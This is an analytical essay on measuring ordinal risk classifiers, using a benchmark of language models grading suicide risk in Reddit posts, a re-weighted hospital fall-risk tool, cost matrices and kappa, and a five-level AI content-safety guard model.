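| Behavior | Active suicidal thoughts with signs such as considering a method | Prompt evaluation | 123 (23.8%) |
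| Attempt | A past or imminent attempt, or an acute crisis | Emergency care | 212 (41.1%) |

To check the labels, three psychiatrists independently rated a random sample of 20 posts. The labels of the other 496 posts are one person's judgement. Each pair of psychiatrists disagreed on two or three posts, never by more than one level, and the QWK for each pair was between 0.938 and 0.957. Krishnan and colleagues point out that 20 posts is a small sample. By the exact method used for the Lille study, finding no distant disagreements in 20 posts is compatible with a true rate of up to 17%. A random sample of 20 would also contain only about two posts at the Ideation level, where every system performs worst.

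### How the measures rank the systems

The methods fall into four groups. Two use OpenAI's moderation service, which gives each text scores for self-harm content. The researchers used cut-offs to convert these scores to levels, taking the highest relevant score in one version and a weighted combination of three scores in the other. Twelve are language models given a prompt by Kim that defines the levels but includes no examples (a "zero-shot" prompt). Four are models trained on the labelled posts, with each post graded by a version not trained on it. The last three combine the outputs of several systems.

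Five of the seven measures are accuracy, macro F1, QWK, MAE and within-one accuracy. The sixth, weighted F1, is the average of the levels' F1 scores, weighted by each level's number of posts. The seventh, high-risk F1, groups Indicator and Ideation as low risk and Behavior and Attempt as high risk, then gives the F1 score for the high-risk group. The table shows nine of the methods. Its last row gives the scores of a program that always answers "Attempt", calculated from the number of posts at each level.

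| Method | Accuracy | Within-one | MAE | QWK | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 | High-risk F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.591 | 0.888 | 0.537 | 0.696 | 0.562 | 0.616 | 0.836 |
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 0.568 | 0.833 | 0.669 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.502 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, conservative prompt | 0.531 | 0.907 | 0.580 | 0.675 | 0.526 | 0.563 | 0.818 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.524 | 0.880 | 0.614 | 0.656 | 0.520 | 0.553 | 0.773 |
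| GPT-5.5 | 0.516 | 0.876 | 0.636 | 0.631 | 0.505 | 0.543 | 0.789 |
| GPT-4o | 0.512 | 0.857 | 0.649 | 0.625 | 0.509 | 0.548 | 0.724 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.494 | 0.928 | 0.587 | 0.684 | 0.498 | 0.509 | 0.855 |
| OpenAI moderation, weighted | 0.494 | 0.855 | 0.680 | 0.604 | 0.395 | 0.479 | 0.860 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, chain of thought | 0.450 | 0.810 | 0.824 | 0.468 | 0.435 | 0.444 | 0.710 |
| Always "Attempt" | 0.411 | 0.649 | 1.186 | 0 | 0.146 | 0.239 | 0.787 |

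Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap Anthropic model, ranks first among the 21 methods on five of the seven measures. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight Meta model, ranks first on within-one accuracy, and the weighted moderation score ranks first on high-risk F1.

Lower down, the order changes more from one measure to another. TF-IDF with logistic regression is a simple method that counts the words in a post, gives more weight to distinctive ones and learns which words go with which level. It has the second-highest accuracy of the 21 methods, but it never predicts Ideation. It has so few examples of that level to learn from that it gets higher accuracy by choosing among the other three. Its F1 score for Ideation is zero, which lowers its macro F1 to 0.400, and it ranks thirteenth on QWK. Llama ranks second on QWK but is tied for fifteenth on accuracy with the weighted moderation score.

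In an earlier test of language models on C-SSRS levels, the best model also depended on the measure. In *Evaluating Reasoning LLMs for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2025), Claude had the best accuracy (0.733) and F1, Mistral had the best MAE (0.440) and GPT had the best rank correlation. Mistral also had the best QWK, 0.877, but Claude's was almost the same at 0.876. These QWK values are not comparable with Claude Haiku 4.5's 0.696 on the Reddit posts, because QWK divides the mean squared distance by the distance expected by chance, which was about 8.4 in the 2025 test, three times as large as on the Reddit posts. Claude therefore had a higher QWK than Haiku even though its mean squared distance, 1.04, was larger.

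### The number of errors of each size

On a scale of four levels, no error can be larger than three, so the breakdown of MAE used for the Korean study now gives the number of errors of each size. The share of three-level errors is

$$P(d = 3) = \text{MAE} - (1 - \text{accuracy}) - (1 - \text{within-one accuracy}).$$

The rest follow by subtraction. With 516 posts, three decimal places are enough to fix the exact counts.

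| Method | Right | One level off | Two levels | Three levels | Mean squared distance | Distance expected by chance | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 305 | 153 | 50 | 8 | 0.82 | 2.71 | 0.696 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 255 | 224 | 32 | 5 | 0.77 | 2.43 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4o | 264 | 178 | 65 | 9 | 1.01 | 2.68 | 0.625 |
| OpenAI moderation, weighted | 255 | 186 | 60 | 15 | 1.09 | 2.75 | 0.604 |
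| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 293 | 137 | 50 | 36 | 1.28 | 3.20 | 0.600 |

Haiku has the best quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) and mean absolute error (MAE), but it makes 58 distant errors, compared with Llama's 37. Its MAE is lower than Llama's because it gets 50 more posts exactly right. Distant errors make up 27% of Haiku's errors and 14% of Llama's, although Krishnan and colleagues write that Haiku keeps its errors adjacent.

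Llama also has the smaller mean squared distance, 0.77 compared with Haiku's 0.82. Haiku has the higher QWK only because its distance expected by chance is larger, as happened with the random forest in the Korean study. An evaluator who wants to know which model makes smaller squared errors on a fixed set of posts can compare the squared distances directly.

The same effect helps TF-IDF, whose mean squared distance is 18% larger than the moderation score's although their QWKs are almost equal. Its 36 three-level errors all confuse Indicator with Attempt, the two ends of the scale, and affect more than one in ten of the 339 posts at those levels. Such an error treats someone in an acute crisis as a bystander, or the reverse. TF-IDF's accuracy of 0.568 and QWK of 0.600 do not show how common these errors are.

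### High-risk F1 and flagging every post

GPT-4o and the weighted moderation score are close on most measures. Their accuracies are 0.512 and 0.494, their QWKs are 0.625 and 0.604, and they make 74 and 75 distant errors. But the moderation score has a much higher high-risk F1, at 0.860 compared with 0.724 for GPT-4o.

The moderation score and GPT-4o differ mostly in the direction of their errors. The moderation score tends to predict Attempt, including for 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts. The errors on Behavior posts don't affect high-risk F1, because Behavior and Attempt are both in the high-risk group, but the errors on Ideation posts count as false alarms. GPT-4o more often predicts too low a level. Its F1 of 0.724 means that it missed between 42 of the 335 high-risk posts, if it wrongly flagged every low-risk post, and 145, if it raised no false alarms. The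 moderation score missed at most about 66.

High-risk F1 is lenient towards false alarms when most posts are high-risk. It can be written as

$$\text{high-risk } F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{high-risk posts flagged}}{\text{all posts flagged} + \text{all high-risk posts}}.$$

Flagging one more post as high-risk adds 1 to the denominator of F1, and adds 2 to the numerator if the post is high-risk. This raises the expected score when the chance that the post is high-risk exceeds half the current F1. At GPT-4o's score of 0.724, that threshold is 36%, so the model could raise its score by flagging some posts that are more likely to be low-risk than high-risk.

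Taken to the extreme, a program that calls every post high-risk flags all 516, including the 335 that belong there, and scores

$$\frac{2 \times 335}{516 + 335} \approx 0.79.$$

Seven of the twelve language-model results, including those of GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5, have a lower high-risk F1 than the 0.79 a platform would get by treating everyone as being in danger. The moderation score's 0.860 is a modest improvement on 0.79. The baseline in Krishnan and colleagues' table picks levels at random with equal chances and has a high-risk F1 of only 0.565, so weak results look good by comparison.

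The baseline also depends on the mix of posts. *Hierarchical Dual-Head Model for Suicide Risk Assessment via MentalRoBERTa* (2025) uses the same four level names for Reddit data in which Behavior and Attempt are much rarer than the lower levels. If a fifth of the posts were high-risk, flagging every post would score only 0.33.

The result can shift a lot, as it does on Krishnan and colleagues' second test set of 405 single sentences written by a clinician. A third of the sentences are high-risk, so flagging every sentence as high-risk would score 0.50. The two moderation scores get 0.43 and 0.40, while the language models get between 0.84 and 0.93. The researchers say the moderation scores did poorly because they over-estimated the risk in less serious statements. That cannot be the full explanation, because a system that caught every high-risk sentence would score at least 0.50 however many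 false alarms it raised. The two moderation scores must have missed at least 18% and 24% of the high-risk sentences, respectively.

Reporting precision and recall for the high-risk group separately would avoid most of this confusion. The program that flags everything would then show a recall of 100% and a precision of 65%, and readers could decide whether the false alarms were worth it.

### Precision and recall adapted to ordered levels

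Researchers on suicide risk had looked for a way to show the direction of errors well before this benchmark. In 2019, Manas Gaur and colleagues redefined false positives and false negatives for ordered levels. They also published a data set of 500 Reddit users, whom four psychiatrists had placed on five levels. Krishnan and colleagues took the names of their four levels from that scale, whose fifth and lowest level was for people offering support.

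Sawhney, Neerkaje and Gaur (2022), in *A Risk-Averse Mechanism for Suicidality Assessment on Social Media*, restate the definitions. A false positive is any case in which the predicted level is higher than the actual one, and a false negative is any case in which it is lower. Each is expressed as a share of all cases. If $a$ is the share of exactly correct predictions, $o$ the share of over-estimates and $u$ the share of under-estimates, then

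$$\text{graded precision} = \frac{a}{a+o}, \qquad \text{graded recall} = \frac{a}{a+u}.$$

Graded precision and recall describe the entire scale, whereas ordinary precision and recall describe one level at a time. Low graded precision means a system often overestimates risk, and low graded recall means it often underestimates risk.

Classifier A from the first section gets 80 of 100 cases right, over-estimates 13 and under-estimates 7. Its graded precision is 80/93, or 0.86, and its graded recall is 80/87, or 0.92. Classifier B also over-estimates 13 and under-estimates 7, so it has the same scores, although it makes ten three-level errors and A makes none. The graded measures distinguish errors only by direction, and MAE and QWK only by size, so the two kinds of measure complement each other.

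Many studies combine the two graded measures into an F-score, which is less useful. Every prediction is right, too high or too low, so $a + o + u = 1$, and the harmonic mean simplifies to

$$\text{graded F-score} = \frac{2a}{2a + o + u} = \frac{2a}{1+a}.$$

The graded F-score depends only on accuracy, so ranking systems by it gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. This ranking discards the information about the direction of errors that the graded measures were meant to add.

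*Protective Factor-Aware Dynamic Influence Learning for Suicide Risk Prediction on Social Media* (2025) presents a model that predicts the risk level of a Reddit user's next post, and compares it with several language models. On the study's own data, the new model has a graded F-score of 0.662 and GPT-4 has 0.369. The researchers criticise the language models for over-estimating risk. The published figures imply that GPT-4 is right in about 23% of cases, too high in 71% and too low in 6%, while the new model is right in about 49%, too high in 11% and too low in 40%. The new model is much more accurate, but its F-score doesn't show how often it under-estimates risk.

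A related confusion between precision and recall affects claims about systems that can decline to answer. Sawhney and colleagues built a model that passes uncertain cases to a human expert, and they report that it refrains from 83% of incorrect predictions. By their definition, 83% is the share of declined cases that the model would have got wrong. It declined 15% of cases, so it avoided errors in about 12.5% of all cases. Without the option to decline, it was wrong in 52% of cases, so declining avoided roughly a quarter of its errors. Soun, Neerkaje and colleagues (2024), in *RISE*, define the measure the same way and describe their 84% in similar words.

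### Examples and reasoning in the prompt

Krishnan and colleagues also tested whether examples in the prompt would help Haiku. They set aside 64 posts, 16 from each level, used up to all 64 as labelled examples, and scored the model on the remaining 452. QWK rose from 0.698 with no examples to a high of 0.769 with about 32. MAE fell from 0.529 to 0.440, and accuracy rose from 0.597 to 0.648. Macro F1 rose only slightly, from 0.555 to 0.567.

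About three quarters of the fall in MAE comes from Haiku making fewer errors, and the rest from its errors being smaller. Macro F1 can stay flat despite 23 more correct answers because Ideation makes up a quarter of the score but only 38 of the 452 posts. The gains were most likely at the common levels, though the study doesn't give results for each level.

The researchers conclude that Kim's definitions in the prompt made the difference to performance and that examples, among other things, did not. That is fair by macro F1, but by QWK the examples also look important. They raised QWK by 0.071, compared with the 0.092 that separates Haiku without examples from the weighted moderation score.

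It also affects the study's conclusion about reasoning. On the Reddit posts, asking Haiku to reason step by step before answering made it worse on all seven measures. Krishnan and colleagues report that the effect reversed on the 405 clinician-written sentences, where reasoning helped:

| Claude Haiku 4.5 on 405 sentences | Accuracy | Macro F1 | MAE | QWK | High-risk F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
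| Direct answer | 0.721 | 0.671 | 0.284 | 0.878 | 0.879 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 0.765 | 0.685 | 0.277 | 0.830 | 0.852 |

Accuracy, macro F1 and MAE improved, but QWK and high-risk F1 got worse. The direct answers include 113 errors that add up to 115 levels, so at most two of them can be distant. With reasoning, there are only 95 errors, but they add up to 112 levels, so between 9 and 17 are distant. Reasoning made Haiku right more often and badly wrong more often. For a system that decides who receives emergency help, it is doubtful whether that is an improvement. (GPT-5.5, which always reasons before answering, beat Haiku's direct answers on all five measures.)

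### Which differences are larger than chance

The researchers estimated the uncertainty of their results with a bootstrap. They drew 516 posts at random from the original 516, allowing repeats, and recalculated the measures. They did this 2,000 times. The interval for each measure covers the middle 95% of its 2,000 values.

| Method | Macro F1 | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.519 to 0.599 | 0.635 to 0.748 |
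| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.455 to 0.538 | 0.631 to 0.731 |
| GPT-4o | 0.468 to 0.546 | 0.566 to 0.683 |
| OpenAI moderation, weighted | 0.354 to 0.439 | 0.540 to 0.657 |
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 0.371 to 0.429 | 0.533 to 0.662 |

On macro F1, Haiku's interval lies entirely above the moderation score's. On QWK the two intervals overlap, but requiring no overlap is too strict a test for a difference. Judging by the widths of the intervals, if the two methods' sampling errors were independent, the interval for the difference of 0.092 would run from about 0.01 to 0.17, which excludes zero. Both methods graded the same posts, so a post that is hard for one is probably hard for the other, which would make the interval narrower. It is better to calculate the difference between two systems in each bootstrap sample and report an interval for that difference.

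Haiku's QWK is 0.012 higher than Llama's, a gap well within chance. Llama's share of distant errors is 4.1 percentage points lower than Haiku's, with an interval of roughly 0.6 to 7.6 if the two shares are treated as independent. The evidence that Llama makes fewer distant errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that Haiku has the higher QWK, although this comparison was chosen after seeing the results, which calls for some caution.

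These intervals reflect only the choice of posts. They would be the same if half of Kim's labels were debatable.

### Limits of the benchmark

Kim defined the risk levels, labelled the posts and wrote the prompt for the language models. He wrote the definitions and the prompt before labelling anything, so the labels could not have influenced the prompt. But the prompt still gave the models this psychiatrist's way of thinking about risk, which the moderation service did not receive. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that a higher score means closer agreement with one clinician, not greater correctness. This may partly explain why Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model, scores below Haiku on all seven measures.

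The comparison with the moderation service also changes both the instructions and the type of system. The researchers say the missing test is to give the same language models a prompt that names the scale without defining its levels. They chose the moderation cut-offs by looking at how the scores were distributed across the levels in the same 516 posts, which could make the moderation results look better than they should. But they didn't search for the best cut-offs, which could make the results look worse.

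Another difficulty is that a single post gives little information about its author. The labels are based on the text alone, with no interview, medical history or information about what happened afterwards. The lowest level may be especially uncertain. For *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality on Reddit*, Gaur, Aribandi and colleagues (2021) had psychiatrists relabel the 2019 data post by post, and dropped the 52 users at the Indicator level because the psychiatrists disagreed too much about them.

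Every post in the benchmark comes from a forum about suicide, so the benchmark cannot show how often a system would flag ordinary messages. If a company plans to screen all its users' conversations, this limitation matters more than any difference in the tables above. Suppose one message in 1,000 is high-risk, and a system catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 messages, it would flag 90 high-risk ones and 999 others, a precision of about 8%. Krishnan and colleagues are now collecting a second sample that includes posts unrelated to self-harm, and plan to report detection and severity separately.

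## Hospital fall risk and the unequal cost of errors

Nurses at Johns Hopkins hospitals assess each patient's risk of falling about twice a day with the Johns Hopkins Fall Risk Assessment Tool, a checklist that gives points for factors such as age, incontinence, confusion and difficulty walking. A total below 6 means low risk, 6 to 13 means moderate risk, and above 13 means high risk. Experts chose the original points. *Joint Score-Threshold Optimization for Interpretable Risk Assessment* (Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues, 2025) recalculated the points from the records of 54,209 admissions to three hospitals, using a method that treats some errors as worse than others.

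The researchers kept the thresholds at 6 and 13 so that hospitals could adopt the new points without changing their protocols. The points for altered awareness of surroundings rose from 1 to 13, those for needing help to move about rose from 2 to 7, and those for a fall in the past six months dropped from 5 to 1. An 82-year-old who is incontinent, needs help to move about and takes one drug that raises the risk of falls would score 3 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 10 with the old points, which is moderate risk, and 2 + 6 + 7 + 2 = 17 with the new ones, which is high risk.

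### Patients whose true risk is unknown

Reference labels are hard to obtain here because precautions can prevent the falls that would show a patient was at high risk. If a patient had a bed alarm and did not fall, the alarm may have prevented a fall or may have been unnecessary. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues therefore labelled only the two extremes. Patients who fell count as high risk, whatever precautions the staff took. Patients who did not fall count as low risk only if they received none of 13 intensive measures, such as bed alarms and constant observation. The other 38,643 patients, 82% of those in the study, have no label, and no patient has the label "moderate".

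Both labels are rough, since a low-risk patient can fall and a high-risk patient can avoid falling. The team's follow-up study, *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues, 2026), instead labelled patients as high risk if they had consistently received many intensive precautions, and as low risk if they had consistently received at most one. It includes 437 patients who fell, the same number as the 2025 study, but labels 108 of them low risk. One of its revised versions of the tool rates 29 of those 108 patients low, up from 22 with the current points. This change is an improvement under the follow-up's labels, but it adds seven serious under-estimations under the 2025 labels.

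### Penalties and caps

The 2025 method searches for the whole-number points that give the smallest total penalty. The penalty grows with the number of levels by which a prediction is wrong, and is three times as large for an under-estimation as for an over-estimation of the same size. The researchers also gave the two labelled groups equal total weight. The low-risk group in the training data is 18 times as large as the group of patients who fell, so each patient who fell counts 18 times as much as a low-risk patient. Rating a patient who fell one level too low therefore adds as much to the total penalty as rating about 55 low-risk patients one level too high.

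The researchers also required that, on the training data, the new points rate no more of the patients who fell as low risk, and no more as moderate risk, than the current points did. Separate caps applied in the same way to low-risk patients rated moderate and those rated high. If the penalty is proportional to distance, rating everyone high gives a slightly lower average than the published solution (1.00 against 1.08, with both groups weighted equally), but the cap on low-risk patients rated high rules this out. The published solution reaches two of the caps, rating 42 of the patients who fell as low risk and 58 low-risk patients as high risk, the same numbers as the current tool.

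### Tight and loose accuracy

Ganjkhanloo and colleagues report two kinds of accuracy. Tight accuracy counts a patient as correct only if the predicted level is exactly right. Loose accuracy also counts every patient rated moderate as correct, so on this scale it equals within-one accuracy. The table gives the results for 1,679 test patients. MAE, QWK and the last column are calculated from the published counts.

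| Measure | Current tool | Re-optimised tool | Always low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who fell, rated high | 26 | 42 | 0 |
| Patients who fell, rated moderate | 51 | 35 | 0 |
| Patients who fell, rated low | 11 | 11 | 88 |
| Low-risk patients rated low | 1,135 | 1,342 | 1,591 |
| Low-risk patients rated moderate | 441 | 235 | 0 |
| Low-risk patients rated high | 15 | 14 | 0 |
| Tight accuracy | 69.1% | 82.4% | 94.8% |
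| Loose accuracy | 98.5% | 98.5% | 94.8% |
| MAE | 0.324 | 0.191 | 0.105 |
| QWK | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0 |

The new points are clearly better than the old ones. Recall of the high level rises from 30% to 48%, and precision from 63% to 75%. But the tool rates as low risk one in eight of the patients who fell, the same share as before.

Neither tight nor loose accuracy is a good measure of these predictions. Rating everyone low gives the best tight accuracy and the best MAE, because 95% of the labelled patients are low risk. Rating everyone moderate would give a loose accuracy of 100%, because the middle of three levels is never more than one level from the reference label. Tight accuracy also counts every moderate rating as an error, because no patient is labelled moderate, even though some of those patients may be at moderate risk.

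### Two systems that MAE and QWK cannot tell apart

Unlike MAE and QWK, the penalty in the fall study depends on whether a prediction is too high or too low. An invented example shows what the two measures can hide. Classifiers C and D each rate 100 cases, 25 at each of four risk levels (low, moderate, high and critical), and each makes ten errors. C's errors are all critical cases rated high, and D's are all low cases rated moderate.

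| Measure | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Within-one accuracy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MAE | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Macro-averaged MAE | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Macro F1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| QWK | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| Signed bias | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Recall of critical | 0.60 | 1.00 |

C misses ten of the 25 critical cases and D misses none, but their first six measures are identical. Numbering the levels in reverse turns C's confusion matrix into D's and leaves every distance the same, so a measure based only on distance gives both classifiers the same score. Signed bias distinguishes them, although errors in opposite directions can cancel.

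### Cost matrices and expected cost

A cost matrix gives each kind of error its own price. This one charges 10 for each level of under-estimation and 1 for each level of over-estimation:

| Reference level | Predicted low | Predicted moderate | Predicted high | Predicted critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Moderate | 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| High | 20 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Critical | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

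Expected cost is the average price per case. Write $c_{ij}$ for the cost of predicting level $j$ when the reference level is $i$, and $n_{ij}$ for the number of such cases. Then

$$\text{expected cost} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\, n_{ij}.$$

C's errors cost 100 in total and D's cost 10, so their expected costs are 1.00 and 0.10.

An expected cost means little on its own because its size depends on the costs assigned to the errors. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, recommends dividing it by the lowest expected cost that can be achieved by giving the same answer for every case. A result above 1 means that the system does worse than that constant answer. In this example the best constant answer is "critical", with an expected cost of 1.50 per case, so the normalised cost is 0.67 for C and 0.07 for D.

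A cost matrix can also change the predictions themselves. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing measures for medical image analysis, points out that picking the most probable level is the best rule only when all errors are equally serious and the base rates need no correction. Suppose a model gives a patient probabilities of 40% for low, 30% for moderate, 22% for high and 8% for critical. Low is the most probable level, but with the costs above, predicting it has an expected cost of 9.8. Predicting high has the lowest expected cost, 1.9.

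### Where the costs could come from

Ferrer advises setting costs with experts in the task. For falls, the experts would weigh injuries and longer stays against the staff time that precautions take. Precautions can also harm patients, since those kept in bed lose strength. Over-estimation can also harm patients in an emergency department. *Pediatric emergency triage systems* warns that rating many minor cases as urgent can make the truly urgent ones wait longer.

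Few people can say directly how many false alarms are worth one missed fall. It may be easier to ask them how likely a fall would have to be before they took precautions. If a missed case costs $R$ times as much as a false alarm, precautions are worthwhile when the probability $p$ satisfies

$$pR > 1 - p, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{1}{1+R}.$$

A nurse who would act at a 25% chance of a fall is implicitly treating a missed fall as 3 times as bad as a false alarm, and one who would act at 9% is treating it as about 10 times as bad. Ferrer shows that net benefit, a measure from medical statistics, weights the two errors in this way.

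### How the results change with the costs

The table uses the published counts for the fall tool to show how the total cost for the 1,679 test patients depends on the ratio. Each level of over-estimation costs 1.

| Cost of each level of under-estimation | Current tool | Re-optimised tool | Always low | Always high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 544 | 320 | 176 | 3,182 |
| 3 | 690 | 434 | 528 | 3,182 |
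| 10 | 1,201 | 833 | 1,760 | 3,182 |
| 60 | 4,851 | 3,683 | 10,560 | 3,182 |

The re-optimised tool has a lower weighted error than the current one at every ratio. It also does better than giving every patient the same rating when the ratio is between about 2.2 and 51. At the study's own ratio of 3, the current tool does worse than rating every patient low risk.

Which set of points has the lowest total cost also depends on how costs grow with distance. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues tested an intermediate set, the starting point for the final search. It rated 9 of the patients who fell as low risk, compared with 11 for the final set, but it made more one-level errors. If costs are proportional to distance, the final set has the lower total cost whatever the ratio of under-estimation to over-estimation costs. If costs grow with the square of the distance, the intermediate set has the lower total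 cost once under-estimations cost more than 18 times as much as over-estimations.

These totals also depend on how common falls are. Patients who fell make up 5.2% of the test set but only 0.9% of all admissions. Ferrer points out that an evaluator can correct for this by using the expected base rates, much as the ambulance section did for QWK. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) develops similar cost-weighted measures for yes-or-no decisions. With falls at 0.9%, the re-optimised tool would have a lower total than rating everyone low only if the ratio were above about 13. This figure is rough because it assumes that the error rates also hold for patients without labels.

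Sometimes the cost ratio decides which of two systems is better. *A novel laypeople mass-casualty assessment algorithm* compares three sets of triage rules on 2,000 patients. mSTaRT over-triaged 15.3% of patients and under-triaged 9.8%, while PRIOR over-triaged 23.8% and under-triaged 5.5%. If every error in the same direction has the same cost, PRIOR is better once an under-triage costs more than about twice as much as an over-triage. The third set, which the researchers designed for untrained bystanders, makes more errors than mSTaRT in both directions, so it is worse than mSTaRT at any cost ratio. Ordinary kappa is highest for mSTaRT, at 0.574, but it doesn't show that the choice between mSTaRT and PRIOR depends on costs.

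### The objection that costs are arbitrary

One objection is that nobody knows the true costs. A researcher could choose a ratio that favours a particular system, and two hospitals with different ratios could not compare their results. Even judgements about how close two levels are can be subjective, as Delgado (2025) notes in *Ord-MAP criterion*.

But MAE and QWK also set penalties for errors, though implicitly. Both penalize an underestimate as much as an overestimate of the same size. *Adapting performance metrics for ordinal classification to interval scale* (Binotto and Delgado, 2025) makes a similar criticism of MAE, which assumes that how serious an error is depends proportionally on its distance. Someone who reports only MAE for a fall-risk tool has in effect decided that missing a high-risk patient is no worse than an unnecessary bed alarm, a judgment few people in a hospital would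 make.

Deriving the penalties for errors from the data avoids having to choose them, but can give strange results. Binotto and Delgado describe a measure, proposed by other researchers in 2016, that multiplies the distance between levels by a factor based on how many cases each level has. In the first section's sample of 40 low, 30 moderate, 20 high and 10 critical cases, the penalty would be 4.5 for rating a critical case as high and 8 for rating a high case as critical. The overestimate gets the larger penalty only because critical cases are rarer.

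Still, the objection is partly right, because the implicit costs of MAE are the same in every study and nobody can adjust them to suit a result. Researchers who use a cost matrix can get some of that protection by choosing the costs before they see the results and by publishing the confusion matrix, so that readers can apply their own costs. They can also report results for a range of cost ratios, as in the table above, and say where the ranking changes. *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty* goes further and treats the costs as a probability distribution.

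### Expected cost compared with weighted kappa

Recent guidance mostly favours expected cost. *Metrics reloaded*, a paper by 73 researchers, generally recommends it over weighted kappa when some errors are more serious than others and their costs are available. The paper argues that kappa was designed to compare two raters of equal standing, while an evaluation compares a prediction with a reference. It also cites the paradoxical results of quadratic weights described in the ambulance section.

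They also criticise kappa because its chance baseline can be easier to beat than a constant answer. For example, classifier B from the first section has a mean squared distance of 1.00 and a QWK of 0.56, which is usually labelled moderate agreement. But answering "moderate" for all 100 cases also gives a mean squared distance of exactly 1.00, so with squared costs B's normalised cost is 1, no better than a constant guess. Its QWK is still well above 0 because shuffling its predictions would produce a larger mean squared distance, 2.28.

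*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends expected cost for all classification tasks. It advises against macro F1 because it turns a single decision about each case into a set of separate yes-or-no problems. *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes* (Ferrer, 2025) makes a similar case for expected cost and finds it surprising that machine learning researchers rarely use its general form. One exception is *Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications* (2026), which uses expected cost as its main measure and also reports MAE and QWK. In one comparison, its new method has a slightly lower expected cost than a rival (1.081 against 1.095) but also a slightly lower QWK (0.803 against 0.804), and differences this small are weak evidence that either method is better.

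Quadratic weights make kappa ignore the direction of an error, but weighted kappa allows any weights. *Asymptotic confidence intervals for the difference and the ratio* defines a weighted kappa for diagnostic tests with a setting for how much a missed case matters relative to a false alarm. If every under-estimation has a weight of 10 and every over-estimation a weight of 1, whatever the distance, weighted kappa is 0.77 for classifier C and 0.97 for classifier D. This would suit researchers who want to keep a chance-corrected measure, but the result isn't comparable with other published kappas. Whatever the weights, a single number also loses information, as *Functional Correlations in the Pursuit of Performance Assessment of Classifiers* (2019) notes.

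### A minimum recall for the dangerous levels

A hospital that can't agree on the cost of each error can set a minimum recall for the most dangerous levels instead. It rejects any system below the minimum and uses MAE or QWK to compare the rest. With a minimum of 0.90 at the critical level, classifier C fails and D passes. The caps in the fall study work similarly, except that they only require the new tool to do no worse than the old one.

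Requiring a minimum recall is a better safeguard than capping the under-triage rate, because the constant guess in the Korean data could meet such a cap while missing every patient at the top level. But a system can reach a high recall by over-predicting danger, as the moderation tools did with suicide risk. Low precision reveals these false alarms. Suppose classifier E makes ten errors on the same 100 cases, each time rating a high case critical. Its critical recall (1.00) and MAE match D's, and its QWK is slightly higher, at 0.963. But its precision at the critical level is only 0.71, while D's is 1.00. If a critical rating summons a resuscitation team, ten of E's 35 calls would be unnecessary.

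Real triage data show the same need for precision. Wong and Wong followed up 226 of the Hong Kong visits, including 130 patients whose illness turned out to be serious. In the table, a false alarm is a less serious case that was assigned to one of the top three of five urgency levels.

| Triage by | Serious cases flagged | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 117 of 130 | 18 of 96 | 90.0% | 86.7% |
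| Language model alone | 122 of 130 | 30 of 96 | 93.8% | 80.3% |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 124 of 130 | 19 of 96 | 95.4% | 86.7% |

Both versions of the language model would meet a minimum recall of 92%, but the nurses would not. The two versions differ in recall by only two patients, which is well within chance. The version with retrieved evidence raised 11 fewer false alarms, which is a statistically significant difference and a good reason to prefer it.

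Precision matters even more when resources are fixed. If a ward has only twenty bed alarms, it is useful to know how many of the twenty patients with the highest scores need one. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) recommends measuring precision and recall within that top group in such cases.

Setting a minimum recall also involves a judgement about how serious errors are. Systems below the minimum are rejected, and improvements above it earn no credit, so a system with a recall of 0.91 and few false alarms could rank above one with a recall of 0.99 and more false alarms. Small samples make the minimum hard to apply. The re-optimised fall tool found 42 of the 88 patients who fell, and the exact 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from roughly 37% to 59%. A hospital that required a recall of 50% could not tell from these data whether the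 tool meets its standard.

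## AI content-safety classifiers and the meaning of their levels

A guard model checks an AI system's inputs and outputs for harmful material. Most guard models label content only as "safe" or "unsafe". *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) introduced SafeAtlas Guard, which has five levels. It grades images, users' requests about an image, and an assistant's responses to those requests. Its levels, from least to most dangerous, are safe core, safe leaning disputed, boundary uncertain, unsafe leaning disputed and unsafe core. The model comes in three sizes, named 2B, 4B and 8B for their parameter counts in billions.

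The middle levels of SafeAtlas Guard describe a dispute, whereas triage levels describe how urgently a patient needs care. This difference changes what MAE and QWK measure.

### How three verdicts became five levels

Three existing guard models classified the requests and responses. GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 use the labels safe and unsafe, and Qwen3Guard uses safe, controversial and unsafe, so there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations of labels. Wang and colleagues put the two unanimous combinations at the ends of the scale and divided the other ten among the three middle levels. To place those ten, they ran the models on two older datasets, BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL, and calculated how often each combination occurred on an item labeled unsafe in the dataset. They put combinations with similar rates in the same level.

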